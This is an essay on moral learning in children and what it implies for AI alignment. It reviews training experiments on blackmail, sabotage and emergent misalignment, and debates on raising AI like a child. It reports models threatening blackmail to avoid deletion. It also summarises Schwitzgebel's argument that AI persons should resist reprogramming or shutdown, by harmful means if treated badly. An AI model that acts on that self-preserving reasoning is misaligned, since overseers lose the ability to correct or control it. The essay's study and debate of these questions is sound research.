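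These results show what follows from the model's assumptions, not how children actually learn. The researchers put the attachments in by hand instead of modelling how they form. Heyes thinks the study of moral learning has too much modelling of this kind. She also objects that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat explicit moral instruction as rare on the basis of one study of two children. They say their model could handle instruction, for example by treating "Family comes first!" as information about the speaker's weights. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, have since applied related ideas to people's judgements about what autonomous vehicles should do, but their study doesn't test how children acquire their values.

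### Telling the accounts apart

All of these accounts allow for both inborn abilities and experience, so we can't choose between them by showing that either matters. They predict different causes for variation in children's moral judgements.

| Account | What the child starts with | What should change her judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Moral nativism | Moral distinctions or intuitions | Culture, within inborn limits |
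| Sterelny and Heyes | General learning abilities, and for Sterelny an evolved readiness for norms | How adults arrange her life and react to her |
| Size principle | General statistical reasoning | Which examples of wrongdoing she meets |
| Commonsense moral theory | Kinds of relationship and some concern for others | Whom she loves and what those people value |

One test would be to study families that punish accidents as severely as deliberate harm. If Mikhail is right, their children should still distinguish the two at about the usual age. If children learn the distinction from examples or from adults' reactions, these children should learn it later or less firmly. Such families may differ from others in many ways, so an experiment with invented rules would be easier to interpret. Researchers could teach three-year-olds a new rule, giving some children examples only of doing harm and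 others examples of both doing and allowing it. They could also vary whether the examples come from everything the rule forbids or only from what one child happened to do. A learner who reasons correctly should limit the rule to doing harm only if all the examples are of doing harm and they come from everything the rule forbids.

Researchers could test the role of attachment by showing children the same choices made by somebody they love and by a stranger. Nichols's account gives no obvious reason for the children to adopt different values, while Kleiman-Weiner's predicts that their values will move towards those of the person they love. The German mentoring trial fits that prediction, but it also fits the other accounts, because the mentors brought new examples as well as new attachments.

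Most twin studies of values don't fit the simplest form of the model well. Under the model, two sisters who love the same mother and live among the same neighbours should end up alike for reasons other than their genes, but most of these studies find little sign of this. The model could explain this result if sisters form quite different attachments outside the family. It fits better with findings on authoritarian and egalitarian attitudes, which are closer to what its weights describe. For these attitudes, researchers have found some parental influence apart from genes.

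The model also only partly explains the young vegetarians. It deals only with people, but adding animals would be easy. A girl who loves the family dog could then bring her principles into line with her feelings and start to give weight to pigs' interests, although nobody at home does. But in the model the same weights govern what a person does and how she judges others, so she should also condemn a classmate for eating a roast beef sandwich, which the vegetarian children mostly didn't do.

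Heyes proposes a more demanding standard for calling a competence inborn. Researchers should show that it varies with children's genes and not with their experience. That would require a detailed record of what children see and hear, including reactions such as winces, alongside genetic information and tests of moral judgement. May suggests that AI systems could also provide evidence. If they don't learn moral rules under the conditions children are in, that might count against Nichols's account. A failure would be hard to interpret, however, because a system might learn nothing from a mother's scolding either because it lacked an inborn moral grammar or because it didn't care what she thought.

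## Experiments on AI: demonstrations, observation and reasons

Researchers can run experiments on AI systems that nobody could run on children. They can make several copies of one model, give each copy different moral training, and put them all in the same situation. Developers need to know which training works, because they can't demonstrate good behaviour for every situation a model will meet.

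In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional workplace dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email reads that the company is about to wipe it and that the man in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe.

### Resisting temptation and explaining why

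*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its models. In three tests, a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then used Claude to write thousands of dilemmas much like those in the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI refused the harmful option, and fine-tuned the model on them. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

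For the next version, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the replies, such as to oppose deception and to think carefully about AI's role in the world. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the replies. The AI in these transcripts also resisted every time, but spent more of its reply discussing its ethical obligations. This training cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

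| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of text | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies of the test, AI resists and gives ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma. He might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI talks the problem through with him. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on the conversations also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone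 but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and talking about ethics was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude compared each reply with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the reply to fit. When the researchers left out this step, the model took the harmful option 19 per cent of the time, hardly better than with no extra training.

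The reasons alone may not explain the drop from 15 to 3 per cent. The AI also analysed its situation in the plainer transcripts, and the extra instructions changed which values it expressed as well as how much it explained. The model may have learned from the reasoning, or from the repeated commitment to honesty, openness and human control.

Anthropic was also testing its own models, and it has a commercial interest in showing that they are safe. Kutasov and colleagues say that other laboratories need to replicate the work. But those laboratories can't simply reuse the published scenarios to test newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that four commercial models did nothing harmful in the blackmail scenario or in one about corporate espionage, and suggests that developers have had time to train against these scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models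 whose initial training came before Anthropic published the scenarios.

Anthropic also improved a model's behaviour by training it on texts that contained no conversations with users. These were documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, in which the narrator describes why the AI acts as it does. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories mattered. They wrote many of them to show good mental health, such as handling criticism calmly, but they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

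A text that states reasons, such as a document explaining why Claude should not deceive people, is explicit moral instruction, even if it is written as a story and no teacher is present. The replies that gave ethical reasons are also partly demonstrations, since they show an AI reasoning aloud. So the experiments are evidence that examples work better with explanation than without it, but they are not evidence that a model can pick up good values without teaching.

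### One set of examples, two values

Examples alone may not be enough to teach a value, because the same behaviour can fit several, as when a child watches an adult give half his winnings to charity. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a demonstration of this by Chloe Li and colleagues, in a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers first trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed certain tastes in cheese to pro-American values, and another copy on documents that attributed the same tastes to a preference for affordable things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of those tastes, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux.

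Both copies learned the same tastes in cheese, but they answered other questions differently. The one that had read about American values took more pro-American positions on policy, while the other favoured accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. Since the examples were identical, the difference must have come from the explanations the models had read beforehand.

An ideal learner would also be unable to choose between the two values by looking only at the examples. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be two values that might lie behind a set of demonstrations *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. After seeing them, the learner's odds should be

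(odds beforehand) × [P(*d*₁ | *V*₁)/P(*d*₁ | *V*₂)] × [P(*d*₂ | *V*₁)/P(*d*₂ | *V*₂)] × …

If both values make every demonstration equally likely, each ratio is 1, and the odds stay the same no matter how many more people choose cream cheese. To tell the values apart, the learner has to rely on what it already believed, an explanation, or a case where the two values lead to different choices.

Li and colleagues call their method model spec midtraining because it comes between a model's general training and its fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour. A model spec is another name for a constitution. During midtraining, the model is trained on invented memos, research reports and blog posts that discuss the spec. The researchers tested the method on two Alibaba models, using scenarios in which an AI facing shutdown can blackmail people, leak data or spy. They compared it with deliberative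 alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers.

| Model | Harmful actions at the start | After deliberative alignment | After model spec midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

According to The Decoder, the documents had to attribute the behaviour to the values, not just mention the two together. Specs that explained the values behind their rules also worked better than bare lists of rules, which models sometimes reinterpreted to excuse harmful acts. For example, a model might treat its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent.

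Specific guidance helped too, as well as reasons. The model did better when its instructions spelled out what its values require than when they gave only a broad principle, such as to behave like an ethical human. So the study doesn't show that a model needs only the right general values and can work out the rest.

### When the examples contradict the explanation

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, an independent team (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the central finding of the cheese experiment and found that the effect is easy to undo. The team trained models to choose crews for trading ships. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

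The researchers next gave the models cases where the charter and profit favoured different crews. Models that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and those that had read about profit took the profitable option 92 per cent of the time. The models had read 190 million tokens of documents about their original motive, but when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the first group followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time and the second took the profitable option 46 per cent of the time.

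A small share of the examples can matter this much because the other 98 per cent fit both motives, so they couldn't help the model choose between them. Suppose a dispatcher who cares about profit takes the profitable crew in nine out of ten conflicts, and one who cares about the charter does so in one out of ten. Each conflict in which the dispatcher takes the profitable crew then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by nine, and three of them multiply the odds by 729. Even if the odds strongly favoured the charter at first, a few such examples would reverse them. Language models don't calculate odds in this way, so this is only an illustration.

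The change did not show in the models' descriptions of themselves. After training with the conflicting examples, the charter models' answers still showed knowledge of the charter, and they expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before. The models resemble the children who urged generosity after hearing an adult do so but kept all their own winnings.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules they had read about but not practised. The charter had seven clauses, and the later examples covered only five. The larger model followed the two remaining clauses 53 per cent of the time if it had read about the charter, against 19 per cent if it hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gains shrank when the researchers removed examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.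 Reading about the charter therefore helped the models follow rules they hadn't practised, but not reliably, and part of the effect came from examples in the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had already reported a mostly negative result in March 2026. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well, and another on as many about AIs that behave badly. The copies differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. After training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, they behaved about equally well in most realistic conversations and didn't differ reliably when carrying out tasks on their own as agents. Training on the documents about bad behaviour sometimes even improved conduct, perhaps because it made the model more alert to the issue.

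Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefits of its documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But its documents were about Claude's own character, and the later training rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's documents were about invented AIs, and its researchers left out safety training to see what the documents did on their own. Plausibly, explanations have a lasting effect only when later training supports them.

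Another study, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), casts doubt on whether the reasons matter at all. The researchers trained models on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, another told the model to follow the rules because they were in its constitution, and the third justified them by a value. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking some of the rules. All the models learned to break them, and the type of reason made little difference to how much they misbehaved.

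The value in the third constitution was loyalty to America, and its reason for avoiding harm was that the country's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems. This reason doesn't mention anyone who might get hurt, so the study doesn't show whether moral reasons would have held up better. The researchers also used only one fairly small model and trained it once on each constitution. Still, their result suggests that stating the reason for a rule may do little to counter rewards for breaking it.

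### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to deal with ambiguous examples, and it needs no explanation in words. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether an AI agent could learn altruism from watching people. Barragan and Meltzoff, who worked on the paper, had earlier run the experiment with toddlers and fruit.

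The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a cook who had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. In the first round, the player's onions were close to the stove, but the cook in the next kitchen had to walk much further for onions. The player could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time. The other cook was a computer program, though the players didn't know this.

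Latino players shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Individuals within each group varied much more than the two averages did, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. We can't safely attribute the whole gap to culture, because the groups also differed in other ways. Women made up 78 per cent of the White players but only 52 per cent of the Latino players, and according to the paper, gender and political leaning may also affect sharing.

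The agents learned from the first round of play, in steps that the computer repeated many times.

1. Start with a guess at the reward function, a formula that scores each moment of the game. It uses 18 numbers, which describe such things as where the cook is standing and whether an onion is on the shared counter.
2. Train an agent to get as high a score as possible.
3. Compare how often the agent and the people end up in each situation.
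4. Raise the score for situations that people reach more often than the agent does, lower it for those they reach less often, and try again.

The agent that learned from Latino players placed more value on the other cook having an onion. Without further training, it also placed more value on sharing in six new kitchen layouts. It had learned more than a sequence of moves, because the shortest route for helping differed between kitchens.

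The researchers then gave the agents a different task. At each step, an agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often than the one trained on White players. But the researchers had decided by hand that "other agent has onion" in the game corresponded to the other agent having money, and that onions in the cook's own pot corresponded to the agent having money. They gave each agent a reward of 1 for having money. The reward for the other agent having money was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 for the one trained on White players.

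Once the researchers had made that translation, it was hardly surprising that the agent with the larger number gave more. The reward also depended only on whether each agent had any money left, so an agent with plenty of savings lost almost no reward by donating a unit. The agents had learned how much weight to give another's needs, but the researchers did the harder work of recognising that money in one task was like onions in the other. The researchers didn't give the donation task to people, so we don't know whether Latino and White participants would have differed in the same way.

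Oliveira and colleagues compare the agents to a child who absorbs the values of her culture by watching. The comparison is fair in one respect, since the agents learned something they could use in a new kitchen without being told that sharing was good. But a child has to discover which features of a situation matter, whereas the researchers gave the agents a list. A child also learns from how people treat her. In the second round, the program helped half the players and did not help the rest, and those who had received help shared more in the third round. The agents didn't learn from this because they saw only the first round. A child may also decide not to be like the people she has watched, which these agents could not do.

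### Learning more than the examples show

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour well outside the subject of its examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. They found that the models then behaved badly on unrelated topics too, for example by giving harmful advice, even though none of the fine-tuning examples showed such behaviour. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

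Here too, the effect of the examples depended on the apparent reason for them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Someone who hides a flaw in a customer's program probably can't be trusted in other matters, but someone who writes one for a security class may be perfectly decent, and the models behaved as if they had drawn that distinction.

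The same paper offers a possible mechanism. It reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful training affected a shared pattern of activity that was already in the model before fine-tuning. When the experimenters blocked this pattern during fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added the pattern to a model that had received no harmful training, the rate rose to as much as 45.4 per cent. On this account, the flawed code brings out a malicious character that the model had already learned to portray, presumably from human writing.

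Other researchers dispute how reliable the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it occurs in models of many families and sizes, but that its cause is unresolved. The paper also cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that common tests can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure the problem almost at once largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths matched, further training could make the model misaligned again. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can clearly have wide effects, but it is much less certain that each one is a lasting change of character.

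A model can even acquire a trait from examples unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, and it became fonder of owls too. A developer who checked the numbers for signs of owls would have found nothing wrong. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred when both models had started as copies of the same model, and generally did not otherwise. Training the second model to imitate a nearly identical model therefore seems to have moved its internal settings in the same direction, which gave it the same preference. It probably did not infer the preference from the numbers.

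Good values can have side effects as well. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained models on one value at a time and measured what happened to the others. If a model sided with some other value in a share *a* of test dilemmas before training and in a larger share *a*′ afterwards, the spillover was

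(*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

For instance, a rise from 40 to 55 per cent gives 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, so training on one value closed a quarter of the remaining gap to 100 per cent on the other. When the share fell, they divided the change by *a* instead.

The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training a model on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. Developers who word a constitution carefully may therefore still be surprised by what a model learns from it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

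### Rewarding good behaviour

If the effects of narrow training in bad behaviour can spread, perhaps those of training in good behaviour can too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested this at OpenAI after Anthropic had published its results. They wrote difficult conversations about health, law, education and other subjects, each designed to test one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction. These conversations made up 5 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning, and it was rewarded for replies that showed the trait. The researchers compared this model with one that had the same amount of training but none of these conversations.

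The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three tests. In a stricter experiment, the researchers used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, including deception and cheating at coding tasks.

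The gains evidently depended on rewarding good behaviour, not just on the subject of the conversations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. The gains weaken the claim that a model has to read the reasons for good conduct before it can behave well in a wide range of situations, since no text explained to this model why honesty matters. Explicit instruction still played a part, because people chose the traits and the graders scored each reply against written criteria.

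Some of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. It refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the other model, and its refusal rate in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was testing its own models, partly with tests that outsiders can't use.

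Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to corrupt the model by training it to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers got worse, but its behaviour on other subjects held up much better than it did in a model that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. We can't tell from this comparison whether the rewards for good behaviour protected the model, because a long course of reinforcement learning might make any model harder to change.

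## The argument from children to AI alignment

In most of these experiments, what a model learned from examples depended on something outside the examples, such as the reasons given with them or the documents it had read earlier. A similar observation about children supports an argument against relying on imitation to align AI.

1. Children become morally competent without simply copying adults.
2. They can do this partly because of what they bring to their experience, such as distress at another child's tears and the ability to work out what caused them.
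3. A system that learns by imitating people may lack both the feelings and the inferences.
4. So imitation alone may give the system good behaviour without the values behind it.

The phrase "without the values" needs a testable meaning. If a model behaved well in every situation, including ones quite unlike its training, it would be hard to say what it lacked. The conclusion therefore matters mainly in situations where a model that had only learned to imitate good behaviour might act differently from one that held the values, as in Anthropic's test in which a model could save itself by blackmailing someone.

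### Models that have read the arguments

Unlike a toddler, a language model has read a vast amount of moral argument. By rough estimates from the homes Dahl filmed, a toddler hears about a victim's pain about 600 times a year. If each remark is 20 tokens long, that is 12,000 tokens a year. At that rate, a mother would need 250 years to say the three million tokens of advice that Anthropic used in one experiment, and those tokens were a tiny addition to what the model had already read.

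Even if nativists are right that toddlers get too little evidence to learn morality from experience, the same isn't true of models, so a model might reach a child's moral judgements without whatever inborn structure the child needs. The claim that children come to hold values of their own is also true only in a modest form. Children extend, misread and sometimes reject what adults teach, but many keep their parents' religion, and every child in these studies had grown up with some correction.

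Training on text can replace some of what feelings do for a child. A child learns from her own distress that something bad has happened to her brother, and a model trained on thousands of accounts of grief may predict better than any six-year-old what will hurt a widow. But the child's distress also makes her want to do something about it, and reading about a feeling doesn't produce the feeling. That motivation matters because, on Grusec's definition, a belief that doesn't motivate anyone isn't a value.

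Yet a model may acquire something that works like a motive. To predict what a compassionate doctor will write next, it has to represent compassion well enough to continue in character, and further training can make that character its usual one. If the character is stable, it may make little practical difference whether the model cares about patients or only acts as a caring person would. But the text it learns from also teaches it to portray malicious characters, which is one explanation for why training on insecure code had such wide effects. Something other than that text has to determine whether kindness or cruelty guides the model's behaviour.

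The argument is therefore strongest against imitation alone, which is not how developers now train their leading models. It is weaker against training a model to imitate replies that include ethical reasons, which improved Claude Sonnet 4 much more than training it on replies without them.

### Raising an AI like a child

Giving an AI a childhood is one possible response to the importance of feelings and inferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this idea in a 2008 essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*, republished on Read the Sequences. The title comes from a science-fiction show in which a captain finds the lever that lets an alien ship fly through asteroids, pries it off and takes it to his own ship, which can then fly through asteroids too. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to raise an AI in a loving family make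 the captain's mistake of ignoring the machinery that the lever controls. Kind parenting works on children because natural selection has built machinery that responds to it.

Yudkowsky supports this with a principle from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it must also sense the cold. Similarly, a child who grows up kind because her parents were kind must have machinery that produces this response. The response can also differ from what she receives. For example, children who grow up hearing a jumble of languages with little grammar develop a grammatical language.

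He concludes that it would be easier to program an AI to be nice unconditionally than to program it to be nice only if someone brings it up well. An AI that only wants to make paperclips would still want that after a happy childhood. He also thinks it would be stupid and dangerous to build a naughty AI that tests its limits like a toddler, since it could just ask what they are.

The principle about fur doesn't fully apply to learning, because a general ability is sometimes simpler to build than a restricted one. For example, a program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply every pair except 6 and 13. A general readiness to learn from other people might likewise need less built-in detail than a fixed list of kind acts.

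The essay also assumes that programmers would write an AI's responses line by line. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would plot against its makers out of resentment only if somebody had programmed it to. But models have threatened blackmail when they faced deletion, though nobody programmed them to. They presumably drew on human writing about what people, and fictional machines, do when someone threatens them. If models can pick up threats from human writing, they can also pick up kindness, so training on it may supply some of the machinery he thought was missing. His main point, that the effect of an upbringing depends on how the learner responds to it, still holds.

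Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for lessons about AI safety, puts more weight on innate social drives. He argues that most children play with each other because they want to, not because anyone makes them. He imagines a robot that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chessboard, then spends ten years playing chess against itself. It lives in the same home as the children but learns only chess. To give it a childhood like theirs, a programmer would have to make it want to play with them, and so would be supplying some of its innate drives as well as its upbringing.

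Byrnes contrasts a child, who says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, with a system that has learned to predict what people say. The system will produce the words in situations where people tend to say them, and will learn to ignore any hunger signal of its own because the signal doesn't help it predict other people. It could learn to say "that's cruel" in the same way. Byrnes grants that a system that had imitated many children might well behave like a child, but says this would be different from growing up as one.

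The experiments with toddlers give Byrnes some support. Two-year-olds left a pool full of balls to fetch a pen for a stranger, so they evidently wanted to help. But nobody can give a programmer a list of the drives involved, and the best-known evidence for an early preference for helpers failed to replicate in a large study. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* recommends finding out why we trust some people instead of treating it as a mystery. One objection in the discussion there is that a huge gap separates a toddler's early social behaviour from the difficult part of human alignment. Handing back a pen doesn't require a toddler to decide what to do with power over other people.

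### Shard theory and its critics

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope are more optimistic about what alignment researchers can learn from people. They argue that human beings are the only minds we know of that reliably come to care about one another, so some process must produce this, and researchers should study it before inventing theories about ideal agents. Some people even come to care about beings far weaker than themselves, as the young vegetarians cared about pigs, which could do nothing for them in return.

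Their account of the process is called shard theory. Filan (2023), who interviewed Pope about it, describes it as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. A "shard" is an influence on a person's decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile.

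1. A girl tells a joke, her friend smiles, and the smile sets off a reward in her brain.
2. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see her friend or to tell the joke.
3. After many such rewards, similar thoughts come to mind whenever she could see a friend, and they influence what she does.

On this theory, genes supply only a crude reward system, and children's values form through experience. Turner and Pope give a reason to doubt that genes could do much more. The idea of death probably doesn't form in the same place in every brain, so genes can't easily hardwire a fear of it. If they are right, AI developers may not need to reproduce a long list of human instincts and could instead aim for a few suitable rewards and the right experiences.

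In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) objects that this comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He cites an analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49 per cent. He adds that many traits become more heritable between infancy and adulthood, whereas he would expect the reverse if genes set up only a few rewards before birth and experience determined the rest. He also thinks the argument about death would wrongly imply that genes can't build a spine or a retina.

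The figures don't refute shard theory, because heritability measures differences between people, not how any one person acquired a value. Suppose two girls both learn to value friendship through rewards, but one inherited a stronger response to smiles. That girl will probably value friendship more, and a twin study would count the difference as genetic even though both girls learned the value from experience. Replying to Miller, one of the theory's developers guessed that genes explain about half of the differences in people's values, and said that the theory concerns how genes influence values, not how much. A comment under *The heritability of human values* similarly suggests that if people have a genetic disposition to fear death, it probably works through learning.

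The comparison with the retina is only partly convincing, since a retina develops in the same place in everyone and a learned idea may not. But Miller makes it harder to believe that the inherited part is simple. If small differences in many genes affect what people find rewarding, the reward system may have a lot of detail that matters. Developers who tried to copy it might leave out something important without noticing, and twin studies wouldn't reveal any part that all humans share.

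Neither side shows that a machine would be safe if it learned values the way humans do. Human reward systems also produce bullies and tyrants, so even a faithful copy of how people acquire values would not guarantee good values.

### Whether an AI should be free to reject its makers' values

If developers managed to give an AI a child's ability to form its own values, it could reject theirs. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik regards this possibility as part of the solution. She writes that parents have always faced the alignment problem, because they raise intelligent, autonomous beings who may share their values but can also change or reject them. Each generation meets a somewhat different world and needs somewhat different values. Caregivers pass on what they know and protect children while they experiment.

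Gopnik contrasts care with a contract, in which each party gives something up to get something back. A father looking after a baby has come to count the baby's interests among his own. She thinks that if truly autonomous AI arrives, people will have to care for it and help it develop its own goals. Her account of parenting is attractive, but it isn't yet a method for aligning AI. She says the goals children invent have by and large served the human community, "at least, so far". A developer would want to know why, and whether the same would hold for a learner that isn't human.

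In *Raising an AI Teenager*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson draws, as Gopnik does, on Ted Chiang's novella about people who bring up digital creatures. She suggests that an AI with good parenting and plenty of experience of the social world might be able to make its own decisions and deserve to. She doubts that it would want to harm us, because it would depend on people for electricity, repairs and software updates, and so would need to understand our goals to get our cooperation. She also points out that people are kind to many less intelligent animals, such as dogs and rabbits.

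Neither reason is very reassuring. A system that needs people has a motive to bargain with them or manipulate them, but that isn't the same as caring about them, and it would lose that motive if it stopped needing them. How we treat other animals also depends heavily on the species. For example, many people who are kind to dogs eat pigs.

Schwitzgebel (2025) makes the fullest case for a right to rebel in a draft paper, *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*. He calls an AI "safe" if we can rely on it not to act against human interests, "aligned" if its goals match ours, and a "person" if it has moral standing like a human being's.

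1. A safe and aligned AI can't reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.
3. So no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants only what is good for the girl she serves. Klara is happy, but Schwitzgebel thinks her makers wronged her by not giving her self-respect, the recognition that she matters as much as anyone else. He argues that it would be odd to think we should recognise the worth of every person except ourselves.

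Schwitzgebel and his co-author Mara Garza distinguish a willing servant from a man who chooses to wash dishes for a living. The man had, or should have had, a long childhood in which to explore his values and perhaps reject his parents'. They argue that an AI person should have the same chance before it settles on a life of dishwashing. Even then, it shouldn't put itself last. A soldier may admirably die to save a child, but dying to save the child's left hand would be a mistake, and a perfectly safe AI would have to make that sacrifice too.

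The argument works only with these strict definitions. An AI that refused to die to save somebody's hand would fail Schwitzgebel's test of safety, but it wouldn't threaten humanity. Many safety researchers would settle for an AI that doesn't deceive people, seize power or prevent people from correcting it. Schwitzgebel would still disagree with them about correction, because he thinks AI persons should be inclined to resist reprogramming and shutdown, by harmful means if people treat them badly enough.

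He also limits his conclusion to AI persons, and he doubts that anyone will know within twenty years whether a given system is one. He advises against making systems safe and aligned unless we know they are not persons, which in practice means avoiding systems whose personhood is in doubt. He takes the risk of human extinction seriously and would allow an exception if a safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity.

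The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) argues that anyone who designs a digital person decides its basic purposes, and that nobody has a right to this kind of control over another person. For Pruss, even giving the AI a long and free childhood would not make this acceptable. If the designer's purpose is for the AI to live its own free life, that is still the designer's purpose. On this view, the only way to avoid the wrong is not to make digital persons.

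*Why care about AI personhood* restates the alignment problem for future AI systems that are persons and will reflect on their own goals and values. If such systems emerge, developers who try to rule out dissent might find that the systems dissent anyway and have learned to hide it.

### Old birds and poultry-keepers

Pruss's objection seems to apply to parents too, because they also shape their children's values. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis tried to explain when this is acceptable. He compared traditional teachers to old birds who teach young birds to fly. These teachers pass on a morality that binds them as well as their pupils. He feared that modern "conditioners" would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

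When a Roman father tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country, he is sharing what he takes to be the truth if he believes it, and conditioning his son if he only finds it useful for boys to believe it. He may use the same words in both cases.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this to AI in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Alignment researchers generally treat values as natural phenomena that engineers can learn to produce, which is close to what Lewis feared. Lewis also imagined one generation that could fix the values of all later ones, and Carlsmith worries that advanced AI could put people alive today in that position. But Carlsmith thinks Lewis's standard is too strict. Lewis held that only an objective morality separates teaching from tyranny, which implies that if there is no such morality, every parent who teaches a child to share is a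 tyrant.

A parent can't avoid this by teaching only what the child would agree to on reflection, because a very young child has few settled values to consult. Carlsmith describes her as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, so her parents have to help form the values that would determine what she agrees to.

Carlsmith also distinguishes creating someone from altering someone. If Joe creates Bob, who will love joy, instead of Alice, who will love only paperclips, he hasn't altered Alice, as he would have by breaking into her house and rewiring her brain. Carlsmith doesn't consider Bob a slave, because Bob can think for as long as he likes and act on what he cares about. Bob is as free as he would have been if chance had given him the same values.

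It is unclear which side of this line AI training falls on. Developers create a model's character partly by changing an existing model. This is like creating Bob if the earlier model has no values, but it may be closer to rewiring Alice if the model has some, particularly when developers retrain a finished model that objects. Carlsmith says the distinction doesn't fully absolve people who align neural networks.

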